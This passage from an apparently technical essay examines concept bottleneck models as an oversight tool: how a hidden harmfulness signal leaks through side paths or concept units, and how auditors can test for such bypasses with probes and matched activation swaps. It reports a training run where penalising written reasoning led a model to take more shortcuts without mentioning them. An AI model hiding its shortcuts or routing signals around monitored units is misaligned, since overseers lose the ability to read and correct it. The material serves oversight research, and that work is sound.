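Another approach controls which parts of the network learn from which examples. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these changes according to an example's label. It alters the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, and leaves the forward pass, which computes the output, unchanged.

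They first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. Images of 0 to 4 could update only the top half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only the bottom half, while a penalty kept the code's values small. The team then trained a new decoder on the bottom half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Limiting the training data would not have had this effect, since a network trained on only one set of digits also encoded the other set well.

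The method also worked with partial labels. In a 303-million-parameter language model, the team routed learning on the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state. Related words that the team had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", then lined up with the same number. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once part of the network has learned a useful feature, that feature reduces the error on related examples, which leaves less error to drive learning of the same feature elsewhere. When only some of the forest stories in a training set had labels, routing the labelled stories and then deleting the routed part reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

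An overseer could use routing to train the concept layer on harmful requests and the side path on everything else. Absorption might then help with harmful requests that the annotators missed, which an ordinary penalty would handle badly. But R can still carry information about harmful requests, because routing only limits what it learns from. A side path trained only on harmless text still has to represent words such as "weapon" and "neighbour", and f can combine them.

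Later versions block more of the unwanted learning. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the original method still lets labelled examples update some weights outside the chosen part. The paper's version blocks those updates directly and trains on ordinary data with the chosen part switched off. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made of many smaller networks, called experts. Among the experts, hazardous text updates only a removable set, and the model processes ordinary text without using that set.

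Both methods are meant to remove knowledge. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make a nerve agent keeps that knowledge out of every path. But recognising that a request is harmful takes much less knowledge, and the overseer wants the model to keep that ability and use it only through the concept layer.

### Penalising a readable channel

All of these methods put pressure on the side path. Pressure on the part that people read can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

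This can happen because training reinforces whichever behaviour scores highest. Suppose a successful shortcut earns a reward of b, mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward by q, and an inaccurate report reduces it by a.

| Behaviour | Penalty on mentions | Penalty on inaccurate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | b − q | b |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | b | b − a |
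| Doesn't take the shortcut | 0 | 0 |

If the builder penalizes only mentions of the shortcut, taking it silently scores highest, however large q is. Penalizing only inaccurate reports makes taking it openly score highest, so the reasoning stays informative but the shortcuts continue. With both penalties, avoiding the shortcut scores highest only when q and a are both larger than b. The builder therefore needs a way to detect shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention.

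The concept loss penalises readings that disagree with the labels, so a low reading on a request labelled harmful raises the loss. If a builder instead penalised the model whenever its harmfulness unit was high, training could lower the penalty by moving the signal from the unit to the side path, without changing the model's replies. The concept loss discourages this shift only where the labels are right.

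## Closing the side path and what then happens inside the concept layer

Penalties are meant to control what passes through the side path, but they leave it open. A builder can instead remove the path, so that f receives only the concept activations. This restriction is guaranteed regardless of the labels or how training went.

### What removing the path guarantees

Take the information that Ĉ and Y together carry about S. You can split it in two ways:

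I(Ĉ,Y ; S) = I(Ĉ;S) + I(Y;S | Ĉ)

I(Ĉ,Y ; S) = I(Y;S) + I(Ĉ;S | Y)

Without a side path, f computes Y from Ĉ alone, so Y adds nothing about S once you know Ĉ, and I(Y;S | Ĉ) is zero. The term I(Ĉ;S | Y) can't be negative. Setting the two lines equal therefore gives

I(Y;S) ≤ I(Ĉ;S)

This is the data processing inequality, and it holds for every S, including facts that nobody labeled. The absence, no-surplus and no-effect conditions also hold, because there is no R to violate them.

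Binary units add a second limit, because a layer of k binary units has at most 2ᵏ states and so can carry at most k bits of information. If the example language model had only its two units and both were binary, f could produce only four different sets of probabilities for the next word, whatever the conversation was about.

This limit hardly matters when the list of concepts is long. Madsen and colleagues report that during pretraining, Steerling-8B used only the 16 strongest of its 33,732 labelled concepts at each token. Even if each of those were only on or off, the choice of 16 could carry about 196 bits, while picking one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17. An overseer therefore can't count on such a layer being too small to hold S.

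Neither limit determines which unit carries what. S can reach the output through a unit named after something else, which is leakage.

### How an accurate unit can carry a second signal

Suppose the only labelled concept is "formal tone", and harmfulness, S, is unlabelled. Both are fair coins and independent of each other. The tone unit takes these values:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.990 | 0.989 |
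| Informal | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The unit is always on the correct side of 0.5, so its concept accuracy is 100%. But f can recover S exactly by magnifying the difference in the third decimal place. If an overseer overwrites the unit with 0.990 on a formal, harmful request, the tone stays formal but the refusal disappears.

Joint training rewards this trick. The small offset raises the average concept loss by about 0.0005, while knowing S lowers the task loss by up to 0.69 if the target depends only on S. The weight λ on the concept loss would have to be about 1,400 before the offset stopped reducing the total loss. Even then, a smaller offset would reduce it, as long as f could still detect that offset.

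Two workshop papers made the problem widely known in 2021. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a unit, and found that a unit could predict its concept accurately while relying on parts of the image other than those showing the concept. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that real-valued activations let the output half pick up information about the target or other concepts.

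Almudévar and colleagues claim that concept bottleneck models never had a bottleneck. They support this with an experiment in which models had to name the shape of an object in simple images, using concepts that carry little information about shape. Two designs that pass only binary concept values to the output half were about 24% accurate. A standard concept bottleneck model, with real-valued activations and no side path, was 99.9% accurate, so almost all of its information about shape must have come through units named after other properties.

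### Two leakage scores and four causes

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing each unit with its own label. Their first score, concepts-task leakage, is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;T) − I(Cᵢ;T)] / H(T))

where H(T) is the entropy of the target. It is positive if unit i reveals more about the target than its label does. For the tone unit above, with a target that depends only on S, the score is 1, the highest possible value. The second score, interconcept leakage, compares the information that two units share with the information that their labels share:

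ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

The team tested whether the scores predicted how far a model's accuracy falls below that of an output half trained on the true concepts when someone sets every concept correctly. Across eight datasets, the correlation with this gap was between 0.49 and 0.84 for the first score and between 0.41 and 0.86 for the second. Ordinary accuracy would have been a poor guide to this gap. On one artificial dataset, two models both scored above 99% on the concepts and about 99% on the task. With all the concepts set correctly, one model's task accuracy rose to 100% and the other's fell to about 70%.

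Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to four causes:

- The concept loss has too little weight. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero, and beyond a λ of about 10 the models either learned the task badly or leaked more.
- The activation can express more than the label. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, and raising λ helped them less.
- The concept set is incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
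- The output half is too simple for the task. A linear output half on a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

An incomplete concept set and a simple output half are also the main reasons builders add side paths. If a builder closes the path without changing either, joint training tends to push the same information into the concept units.

Parisini and colleagues give a hypothetical clinical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts cover. The model may learn to encode the spread in the unit for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that unit would then also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

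### Binary concept layers

An obvious remedy is to round each activation to 0 or 1 before f receives it, as Marton Havasi and colleagues did in 2022. Rounding erases the difference between 0.990 and 0.989. Parisini and colleagues regard a binary layer as free of leakage by definition if the builder also trains the two halves independently. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues had found that binary concepts leak too, though less.

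Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as

I(T;Ĉ | C) = H(T | C) − H(T | Ĉ, C)

This is what the activations add about the target for someone who already knows the true labels. The team estimates it by training one classifier on the labels alone and another on the labels and activations together. On simulated data, the estimates mostly fell as they reduced the leakage, though a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

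Suppose a binary tone unit is always right on harmless requests and wrong on 20% of harmful ones, and the target is again S. If you know the true tone, a mistake by the unit reveals that the request is harmful, so the measure from Makonnen and colleagues gives about 0.11 bits. The first score from Parisini and colleagues gives zero, because the unit is on for half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones.

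With only the one unit, f can't use these mistakes, because it has no access to the true tone. But suppose the layer also has an accurate unit for "informal tone". The two units should always disagree, so whenever they agree, f can classify the request as harmful.

Most concept layers have a lot of redundancy of this kind. In the usual version of the bird dataset, every image of a species has the same labels, so the labels can carry at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, while the 112 binary units can carry up to 112 bits. A jointly trained network could signal S by flipping one unit on half of the images, which would lower average concept accuracy by only 0.45 percentage points, or 0.0015 points in a layer with 33,732 units.

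Independent training removes the incentive for leakage, because g isn't trained on the task and f is trained only on true labels. Some accidental leakage can remain, as with the harmfulness unit that stayed low on every Welsh request, but f can't learn to exploit it during training. Of the designs covered here, binary units with independent training and no side path come closest to a literal bottleneck.

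### Making each unit hold only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues keep real-valued activations but make small offsets hard to read. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation, and they penalise any difference between its average and a target of +3 when the concept is present or −3 when it is absent. The noise then hides an offset of 0.001. If the average differs from the target by d, the penalty is d²/2, which is also the most information, in natural-log units, that the offset can carry.

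The team then trained classifiers to predict unlabelled properties that help with the task. The table's middle columns show the share of uncertainty about these properties that the activations removed, beyond what the labels reveal.

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed: standard model | With strongest penalty | Task accuracy: standard model | With strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
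| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple images of coloured shapes, the method removed all the measured leakage, and accuracy fell to roughly what the labels can support. It removed almost none on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard on varied data. Text is probably more like the photographs than the coloured shapes.

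Weak offsets can also add up across units. Suppose each of 100 units moves 0.1 in one direction for harmful requests and 0.1 in the other for harmless ones. Each unit reveals only about 0.007 bits about S, so an average score per unit would look nearly perfect. But f can sum the offsets, and the total is as large relative to the noise as a single offset of 1, which is enough to predict S correctly about 84% of the time. An overseer should therefore check the sum of the penalties over the whole layer, which is an upper limit on the layer's total leakage.

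Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise I(X;Ĉ), all the information the activations hold about the input. They also reward the activations for predicting the concepts and the target. On the birds, their penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model from 70.8% to 72.7%. It also reduced an "impurity" score, which measures how well each unit predicts the other concepts, from 4.7 to 2.0. After they removed the half of the concepts most useful for the task, impurity was 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it.

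These improvements are weak evidence that the layer has become safe to read. Parisini and colleagues found that the impurity score is noisy and stays above zero even for models that, by their definition, can't leak. In the comparison by Galliamov and colleagues, an independently trained binary model without the penalty scores 3.8, which is worse than the penalised joint model. The objective also favours keeping any information that helps with the task. If S is unlabelled but determines whether the model should refuse, training the activations to predict the target also encourages them to carry S.

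### What closing the path costs

Suppose that the labelled concepts can be read from the input and that the layer holds exactly those concepts. The lowest possible average task loss is then H(T | C), compared with H(T | X) for a network that can use the whole input. The difference is

H(T | C) − H(T | X) = I(T;X | C)

This quantity also measures how incomplete the concept set is. A larger f or more training can't reduce it, and a language model would incur it at every word. Leakage reduces the loss below this limit, which is why pure layers are less accurate than leaky ones.

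*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* includes accuracies for full and reduced concept sets:

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary layer, no side path | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

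With the full concept sets, closing the side path barely lowers accuracy. With only nine animal concepts, it lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points, mostly because of the missing concepts, since even the true values of the nine give only 76.2%. With 22 bird concepts, the true values give 84.9%, so the model loses more accuracy from its errors in estimating the concepts than from the missing ones. The labels also give the classifier an unfair advantage, because they describe the species even when a feature isn't visible in the photograph.

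Parisini and colleagues found similar drops after removing a large share of the concepts. When the output half was trained on the true concept values, its accuracy fell from 100% to 83.6% on the birds, and from 99.9% to 84.0% at telling benign from malignant skin lesions.

For language models, the best evidence is an experiment by Madsen and colleagues on a version of Steerling with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it with and without the residual ε. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage from four options, accuracy levelled off at about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual cut the model's margin over chance by nearly half. The team kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how the drop in accuracy would grow with scale.

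That run didn't close the side path, since the discovered concepts, û, still reached the output. Removing them too would presumably have reduced performance further. But part of the performance loss may come from restricting û to 256 dimensions, which leaves it unable to replace much of what ε carried. In a separate run, the team lifted this restriction while keeping ε, and the concepts' share of the logits rose from about 0.80 to 0.90. They didn't test a model with unrestricted discovered concepts and no residual, which might lose less performance.

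A builder could also close the side path only for the decision to answer or refuse, by having a separate part of the output make that decision from binary concept units alone. The data processing inequality then applies to that decision, while the part that writes the text keeps its side path. But the writing part may still refuse on its own, as Safe Transformer did when its safety bit indicated a safe request.

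### Why a narrow side path can still carry S

Even a narrow side path can leak a yes/no variable such as S, which matters if closing the path completely has too many drawbacks and a builder narrows it instead. Such a variable needs at most one bit, and less on average if one answer is rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, S has an entropy of about 0.011 bits per request, so a side path limited to an average of 0.02 bits per request could carry a perfect copy of it. A per-token limit has the same problem, because a thousand tokens at 0.001 bits each add up to one bit, enough for any yes/no fact about the whole conversation.

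Training also tends to make a narrow path carry the information that lowers the task loss most per bit. In data where the model refuses harmful requests, S determines almost the entire reply, so it would probably be among the last information the path loses as it narrows.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, the side path has only 20 binary units. Adding it to a model with nine animal concepts raised accuracy from about 68% to 91.8%, close to the ordinary network's accuracy.

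Limiting the side path's share of each logit also fails, because a small share can still determine which word gets the higher logit, as in the example of "Sorry" and "Sure".

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the same costs and concludes that concept models should leak, but in a controlled way. The argument, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, splits each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which an edit replaces, and a remainder Rᵢ. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

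- Sufficiency: I(T;R | C) ≈ I(T;X | C). The remainders together supply all the task information that the labels lack.
- Localisation: I(T;C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(T;Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −ᵢ means all the other concepts. The editable part contributes as much about the target as the concept itself does.

To achieve the first condition, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss that the model has when every concept is set to its true value. Under this loss, f receives C and R, so the best it can achieve is

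H(T | C,R) = H(T | C) − I(T;R | C)

Training can't change H(T | C), so it can lower the loss only by raising I(T;R | C). That term is highest when R holds everything useful for predicting T that C lacks.

Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow from a preference for simple solutions, although the objective doesn't enforce it directly. If someone always fills in the correct concept at a known place, reading it there is simpler than working it out again and storing it elsewhere.

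The experiments give this idea some support. One network was trained without a concept loss, but the true values of 22 concepts overwrote 22 of its neurons during training. Those neurons came to predict their concepts with a score of 80.8%, where 50% is chance. The extra term also changed which inputs a leaky model relies on. With the term, the leaky bird model shared 4.3 of its five most important inputs with the strict model, up from 2.0 without it. Two strict models trained from different random seeds shared only slightly more, 4.45.

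The same term made several other designs respond to corrections that previously had no effect on them, and the pattern held on four more tasks. One of these tasks had 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 images of each. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the side path's units during training to keep it from memorising the images.

### Why an overseer may still object

If S is unlabelled and helps with the task, sufficiency requires R to carry it. In the example with labels for locks and tone, a model with benign leakage would have to use the side path to carry the person's intention to break in. So this definition of benign leakage requires a bypass.

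Labelling S doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new loss term trains the model only on corrections, which replace a concept's value with the true one. The true value agrees with any accurate copy in R. In the earlier example with the target C + U, the loss is still zero however C is split between the unit and R, even if the unit gets no weight. The term favours the unit only on examples where R's copy is wrong.

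Copies are often wrong for bird attributes, which are hard to see in some photographs. Harmfulness may be much easier to detect. The chatbot from Sun and colleagues recognised toxic queries 99.96% of the time. If R held an equally accurate copy, only four examples in 10,000 would train f to rely on the unit over the copy. When an overseer then sets "harmful" to a false value to see what the model would do, this creates a conflict between the unit and the copy that almost never occurred in training.

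Good results after corrections can even come from leakage. Parisini and colleagues found this in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", both computed from the input. If training often sets concepts to their true values, the model can learn to put more information about the target into whichever vector is correct for that input. Correcting a concept then selects the vector with more of this information, and accuracy rises even if the model hardly uses the concept itself. They detected this effect on two of five datasets, including the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga cites concept embedding models, among other designs, as evidence that leaky models can remain editable.

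Espinosa Zarlenga partly concedes the safety case, accepting that leakage may make edits unreliable when the data change and may help a model exploit spurious correlations. The paper calls these concerns legitimate but sets them aside because they apply to neural networks in general. That limit is reasonable for a paper about concept models, but an overseer adds a concept layer to get some protection that neural networks in general lack.

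The paper also argues that an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. This seems wrong for a binary layer without a side path, because the concept values completely determine the output, which is what an overseer needs to explain. Such a model may still predict the target badly, so the more accurate model is the better choice for identifying birds.

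### Updating the side path after an edit

The design in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, from October 2026, updates the side path whenever someone edits a concept. For each input, the network predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores and the side-path scores, including how they vary together. When someone sets the concept scores to new values c′, the average of the side-path scores moves from μ_R to

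μ_R + Σ_RC Σ_CC⁻¹ (c′ − μ_C)

where μ_C is the average of the concept scores, Σ_CC holds their variances and covariances, and Σ_RC holds the covariances between the side path and the concepts.

Suppose one concept has an average score of 2 and a variance of 1, one side-path unit has an average score of 1.5, and their covariance is 0.6. If an overseer overwrites the concept score with −2, the unit's average falls by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, to −0.9. The model converts scores into probabilities and then draws each unit as 0 or 1. At these averages, the chance that the side-path unit is on falls from 0.82 to 0.29.

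The design also uses an extra loss term modelled on Espinosa Zarlenga's. With 22 bird concepts, the model identified 68.2% of the birds before corrections and more than 90% once every concept was correct. The linear classifier given only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the side path was still adding something useful. Without the extra term, a version with 500 side-path units hardly responded to corrections, so the update alone isn't enough when the side path is large. With the term, the version with 500 units responded about as well as the one with 20.

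An overseer's edit could miss a copy of S, because the update depends on how the scores vary together for a single input, while a copy shows up as a pattern across inputs. Suppose the harmfulness unit and a side-path unit both average +2 for every harmful request and −2 for every harmless one, with independent random variation around those averages. The two units match almost perfectly over the whole dataset, but their covariance for any one request is zero, so editing the harmfulness unit leaves the copy unchanged. The paper lists this among its limitations. Its training objective may even worsen the problem, because it includes a penalty that pushes links between units towards zero.

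Where the links do exist, the update can change too much, because it moves the side path towards what usually accompanies the new concept value. If requests about locks are harmful more often than requests about gardening, setting "request is harmful" to a low value could make the side path represent gardening more strongly. An overseer who wanted to know how the model would treat a harmless request about locks might then see it respond as if the request were about gardening.

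## Testing a trained model for a bypass

An auditor who has the trained network can record its concept activations, side path R and output for any number of inputs. Leakage scores like those of Parisini and colleagues cover only the named units, so R has to be tested separately. Probes can test the absence and no-surplus conditions, but to test the no-effect condition, the auditor has to change R and observe the output.

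### What a probe can establish

Suppose an auditor trains a probe to predict S from R and measures its average loss L, in bits, on new inputs. No predictor that has only R can achieve an average loss below H(S | R), so, apart from sampling error,

I(R;S) ≥ H(S) − L

If half of the requests are harmful, H(S) is one bit. A probe with a loss of 0.8 bits then shows that R carries at least 0.2 bits about harmfulness. A probe that does no better than guessing has a loss of 1 bit, which gives a lower bound of zero. R could still hold a complete copy of S in a form the probe can't use.

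*Excess Separability* (2026) states the usual view that a failed linear probe is weak evidence of absence, because the failure shows only that a linear rule can't find the property where the researcher looked. A bigger probe helps, but *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a representation can carry information about a variable that no probe of any kind can predict accurately. In its example, the representation preserves the size of a number but not its sign.

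The absence condition covers all the labels together, but a probe that predicts every combination of 20 yes/no labels would need about a million classes. It's easier to train a classifier to tell real pairs of R and labels from shuffled pairs, in which R comes from a different input. If R is independent of the labels, no classifier can beat 50%. In the exclusive-or case, where R is S xor K, the classifier can call a pair real whenever R equals S xor K for the paired labels. It will be right about every real pair and half of the shuffled ones, or 75% overall. Separate probes for S and tone would both stay at 50%.

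To test for a surplus, the auditor trains one probe to predict S from Ĉ and another to predict it from Ĉ and R together. The difference between their losses estimates I(R;S | Ĉ). For the harmfulness unit that stayed low on every Welsh request, ideal probes would have losses of 0.24 and 0.10 bits, a surplus of 0.14 bits. A poorly trained probe on Ĉ makes R look more informative than it is, so the difference isn't a guaranteed lower bound on the surplus. The auditor can reduce this risk by using the same network architecture for both probes and giving the Ĉ probe a shuffled R in place of the real one.

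The probes also have to be nonlinear. In the exclusive-or case, if only tone has a label, R and the tone unit together determine S, but a linear probe given both still does no better than guessing.

### Why finding S in the side path isn't enough

A probe can recover a copy of S equally well whether or not the model's output depends on it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* proves that a probe can recover a variable even when changing that variable never changes the output. Language models hold a lot of information that their predictions don't reveal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists studies in which probes recovered sentence structure, facts about the world and correct answers to questions that the model had answered wrongly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers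 need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information alone.

If R preserves most of the words of a request, a large probe may also learn to judge from those words whether the request is harmful. A common control is to train the same probe on random labels and measure how well it learns them. For S, it would probably be more useful to compare the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of predicting from topic alone. In the toxicity experiment by Simai and colleagues, topic alone predicted the label with 71.4% accuracy, so a probe that reached 73% on R would be little cause for concern.

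In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tried to measure more directly whether a model uses a property. They removed the property from a representation and checked how the model's behaviour changed. They also removed random directions as a control. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the task.

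Their method removes only what a linear probe can find. In the exclusive-or case, R has no linear trace of S, so the method would remove nothing. The model's behavior would not change, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model's refusals don't depend on information about S in the side path.

### Three ways to replace the side path

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes saving activations from a run on one input, using them to overwrite the corresponding activations during a run on another, and observing the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) equates this with an "interchange intervention". To test for a bypass, the auditor keeps the concept activations and replaces only R. The replacement can be R's average over many inputs, its value on a random input, or its value on a matched input that differs only in S.

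The table compares these on five small models, all given the same requests. Half of the requests are harmful, half are formal, and each model has accurate units for both properties. A model refuses when its score exceeds 0.5.

- "Copy, ignored" has R = S, but the score is the harmfulness unit.
- "Copy, used" has R = S, and the score is R.
- "Exclusive-or" has R = S xor K, and the score is R + K − 2RK, which equals R xor K when both are 0 or 1.
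- "Exclusive-or with fallback" is the same, except that the score is the harmfulness unit when R is exactly 0.5.
- "Cooking assistant" refuses a request if the harmfulness unit is on or if the request isn't about cooking. R carries only the topic, and half of the requests are about cooking, whether or not they are harmful.

| Model | Probe for S on R | Same decision after average swap | After random swap | After matched swap |
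|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, ignored | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy, used | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Exclusive-or | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Exclusive-or with fallback | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Cooking assistant | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The average swap detects the bypass in the plain exclusive-or model, because the model's score becomes 0.5 for every request and the model stops refusing. The swap misses the bypass in the version with a fallback, because R is never 0.5 on a real input and the network can respond to that value in any way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers random swaps for the related reason that they always insert naturally occurring activations.

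The random swap flags both exclusive-or models, but only if the auditor compares decisions request by request, because the overall refusal rate is 50% both before and after the swap. The swap also falsely flags the cooking assistant, whose side path does what it should.

Its result also depends on where the random inputs come from. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that average and random swaps delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If an auditor tests only harmful prompts and draws the replacements from the same set, every replacement has S = 1. The model that uses its copy then passes, because each swap replaces one copy of "harmful" with another. If the auditor also draws replacements only from inputs with the same concept activations, the test would miss the exclusive-or bypass too, since S and K together determine R.

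The matched swap gives the right result for all five models. In the exclusive-or case, changing S while keeping the tone fixed always flips R, and therefore the decision. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists this kind of replacement, which uses each input's own paired counterfactual, as an alternative to averages.

A matched swap also tests the effect of editing the concept units, because giving a harmful request the side path of its harmless version amounts to setting the harmless version's concept units to "harmful". The swap tests an overseer's edits only if the overseer sets those units to the activations the network produces for the harmful request, rather than to a round number.

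### Running matched swaps on text

Swaps have to go in both directions, since swapping in only one can miss a bypass. In Safe Transformer, if the bit is held at "unsafe" on a harmful request, replacing the rest of the signal changes nothing, because the bit is enough to cause a refusal. If the bit is held at "safe" on a harmless request, inserting the rest of the signal from a harmful request can trigger the old refusal mechanism and reveal the bypass.

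In Steerling-8B, the auditor has to swap û and ε at the reply tokens. The concept module's output at the prompt doesn't affect the reply, so any model of this design would pass a test that swapped them there. The two replies soon diverge, so it's simplest to feed both runs the same partial reply and compare the next-token probabilities. In designs with the concept layer halfway through the network, later layers may also compensate for a swap, a form of the self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* describes.

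*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) warns that ablation results depend on the replacement value, the measure of change and the reference inputs. The auditor should record the probability of refusal as well as whether the model refuses, because a swap could raise that probability from 5% to 45% without changing the recorded outcome.

The same paper proposes a useful control, measuring how much of the effect any change of the same size in the same place would have caused. For text, the auditor could swap side paths between two equally harmful paraphrases. If these swaps change the refusal probability as much as the matched swaps do, the model may be responding to the wording and not to S. If the rewriter changed more than harmfulness in a matched pair, the matched swap tests those other changes too, which is the same problem that flawed pairs cause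 in training.

### What steering one concept did to the others

The tests so far concern one variable, but an edit to harmfulness should also leave tone and topic unchanged. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025) tested this kind of separation in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues generated their sentences from a grammar with four known concepts, so they could make two properties, such as scientific subjects and positive sentiment, occur together more often.

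The concepts looked well separated when measured by correlation. Each linear probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others. But each concept was spread over several of the sparse autoencoders' features, and probes typically needed about ten features to reach their best performance.

The team then steered the model by setting the feature that correlated best with each concept to five times its highest value in training. They used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. Their selectivity score divides the absolute change in the target concept by the sum of the absolute changes in unrelated ones. A score of 1 means the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. The table shows scores for autoencoders trained on data in which the two chosen properties had a correlation of 0.1.

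| Type of autoencoder | Pythia: average | Pythia: best | Gemma: average | Gemma: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Keeps only the strongest features | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

An average of 0.25 means the side effects added up to roughly four times the intended effect. The sum covers several other concept values, so each side effect could still be smaller than the intended effect.

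Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every reported setting. The features didn't interact, but each one changed several concepts. So even if a concept unit and a side path don't interact, editing the unit may change other concepts too.

Part of the spillover may come from steering at five times a feature's maximum, which could push the network into states it never normally enters. The sentences were also simple, and the team measured probe outputs, not generated text. Still, the probes and correlations did not indicate that spillover would occur, even with only four concepts and perfect labels. An auditor should therefore edit each labelled concept in turn and measure the effect on all the others.

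### How much a sample can show

Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin of error on their Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of predictions that stay the same when the side path is off. For n independent inputs, the chance that the measured share is wrong by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 inputs, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. In an example with a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%. Their formula actually gives 55.7% to 64.3%, and a margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 inputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold for any true rate, but even the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 3 points here.

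For matched swaps, the auditor hopes to see no failures. If there are none, the auditor can calculate a tighter limit on the failure rate than Hoeffding's inequality gives. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests and a rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of about 2.2%.

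At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that receives a million such requests a day would still fail on 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes independent tests of the right kind, and an audit can easily fall short of that:

- If the 3,000 pairs come from 30 templates with different names filled in, they may be worth only 30 tests. The limit is then 9.5%.
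- If one ordinary request in a thousand is harmful, 3,000 ordinary requests include only about three harmful ones. The auditor has to sample harmful requests separately to learn much about them.
- If the test set contains ten pairs in Welsh, a perfect result on them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% for Welsh.
- If a builder tries 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 3,000 tests. The winner needs a fresh test set.

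### Inputs unlike the test set

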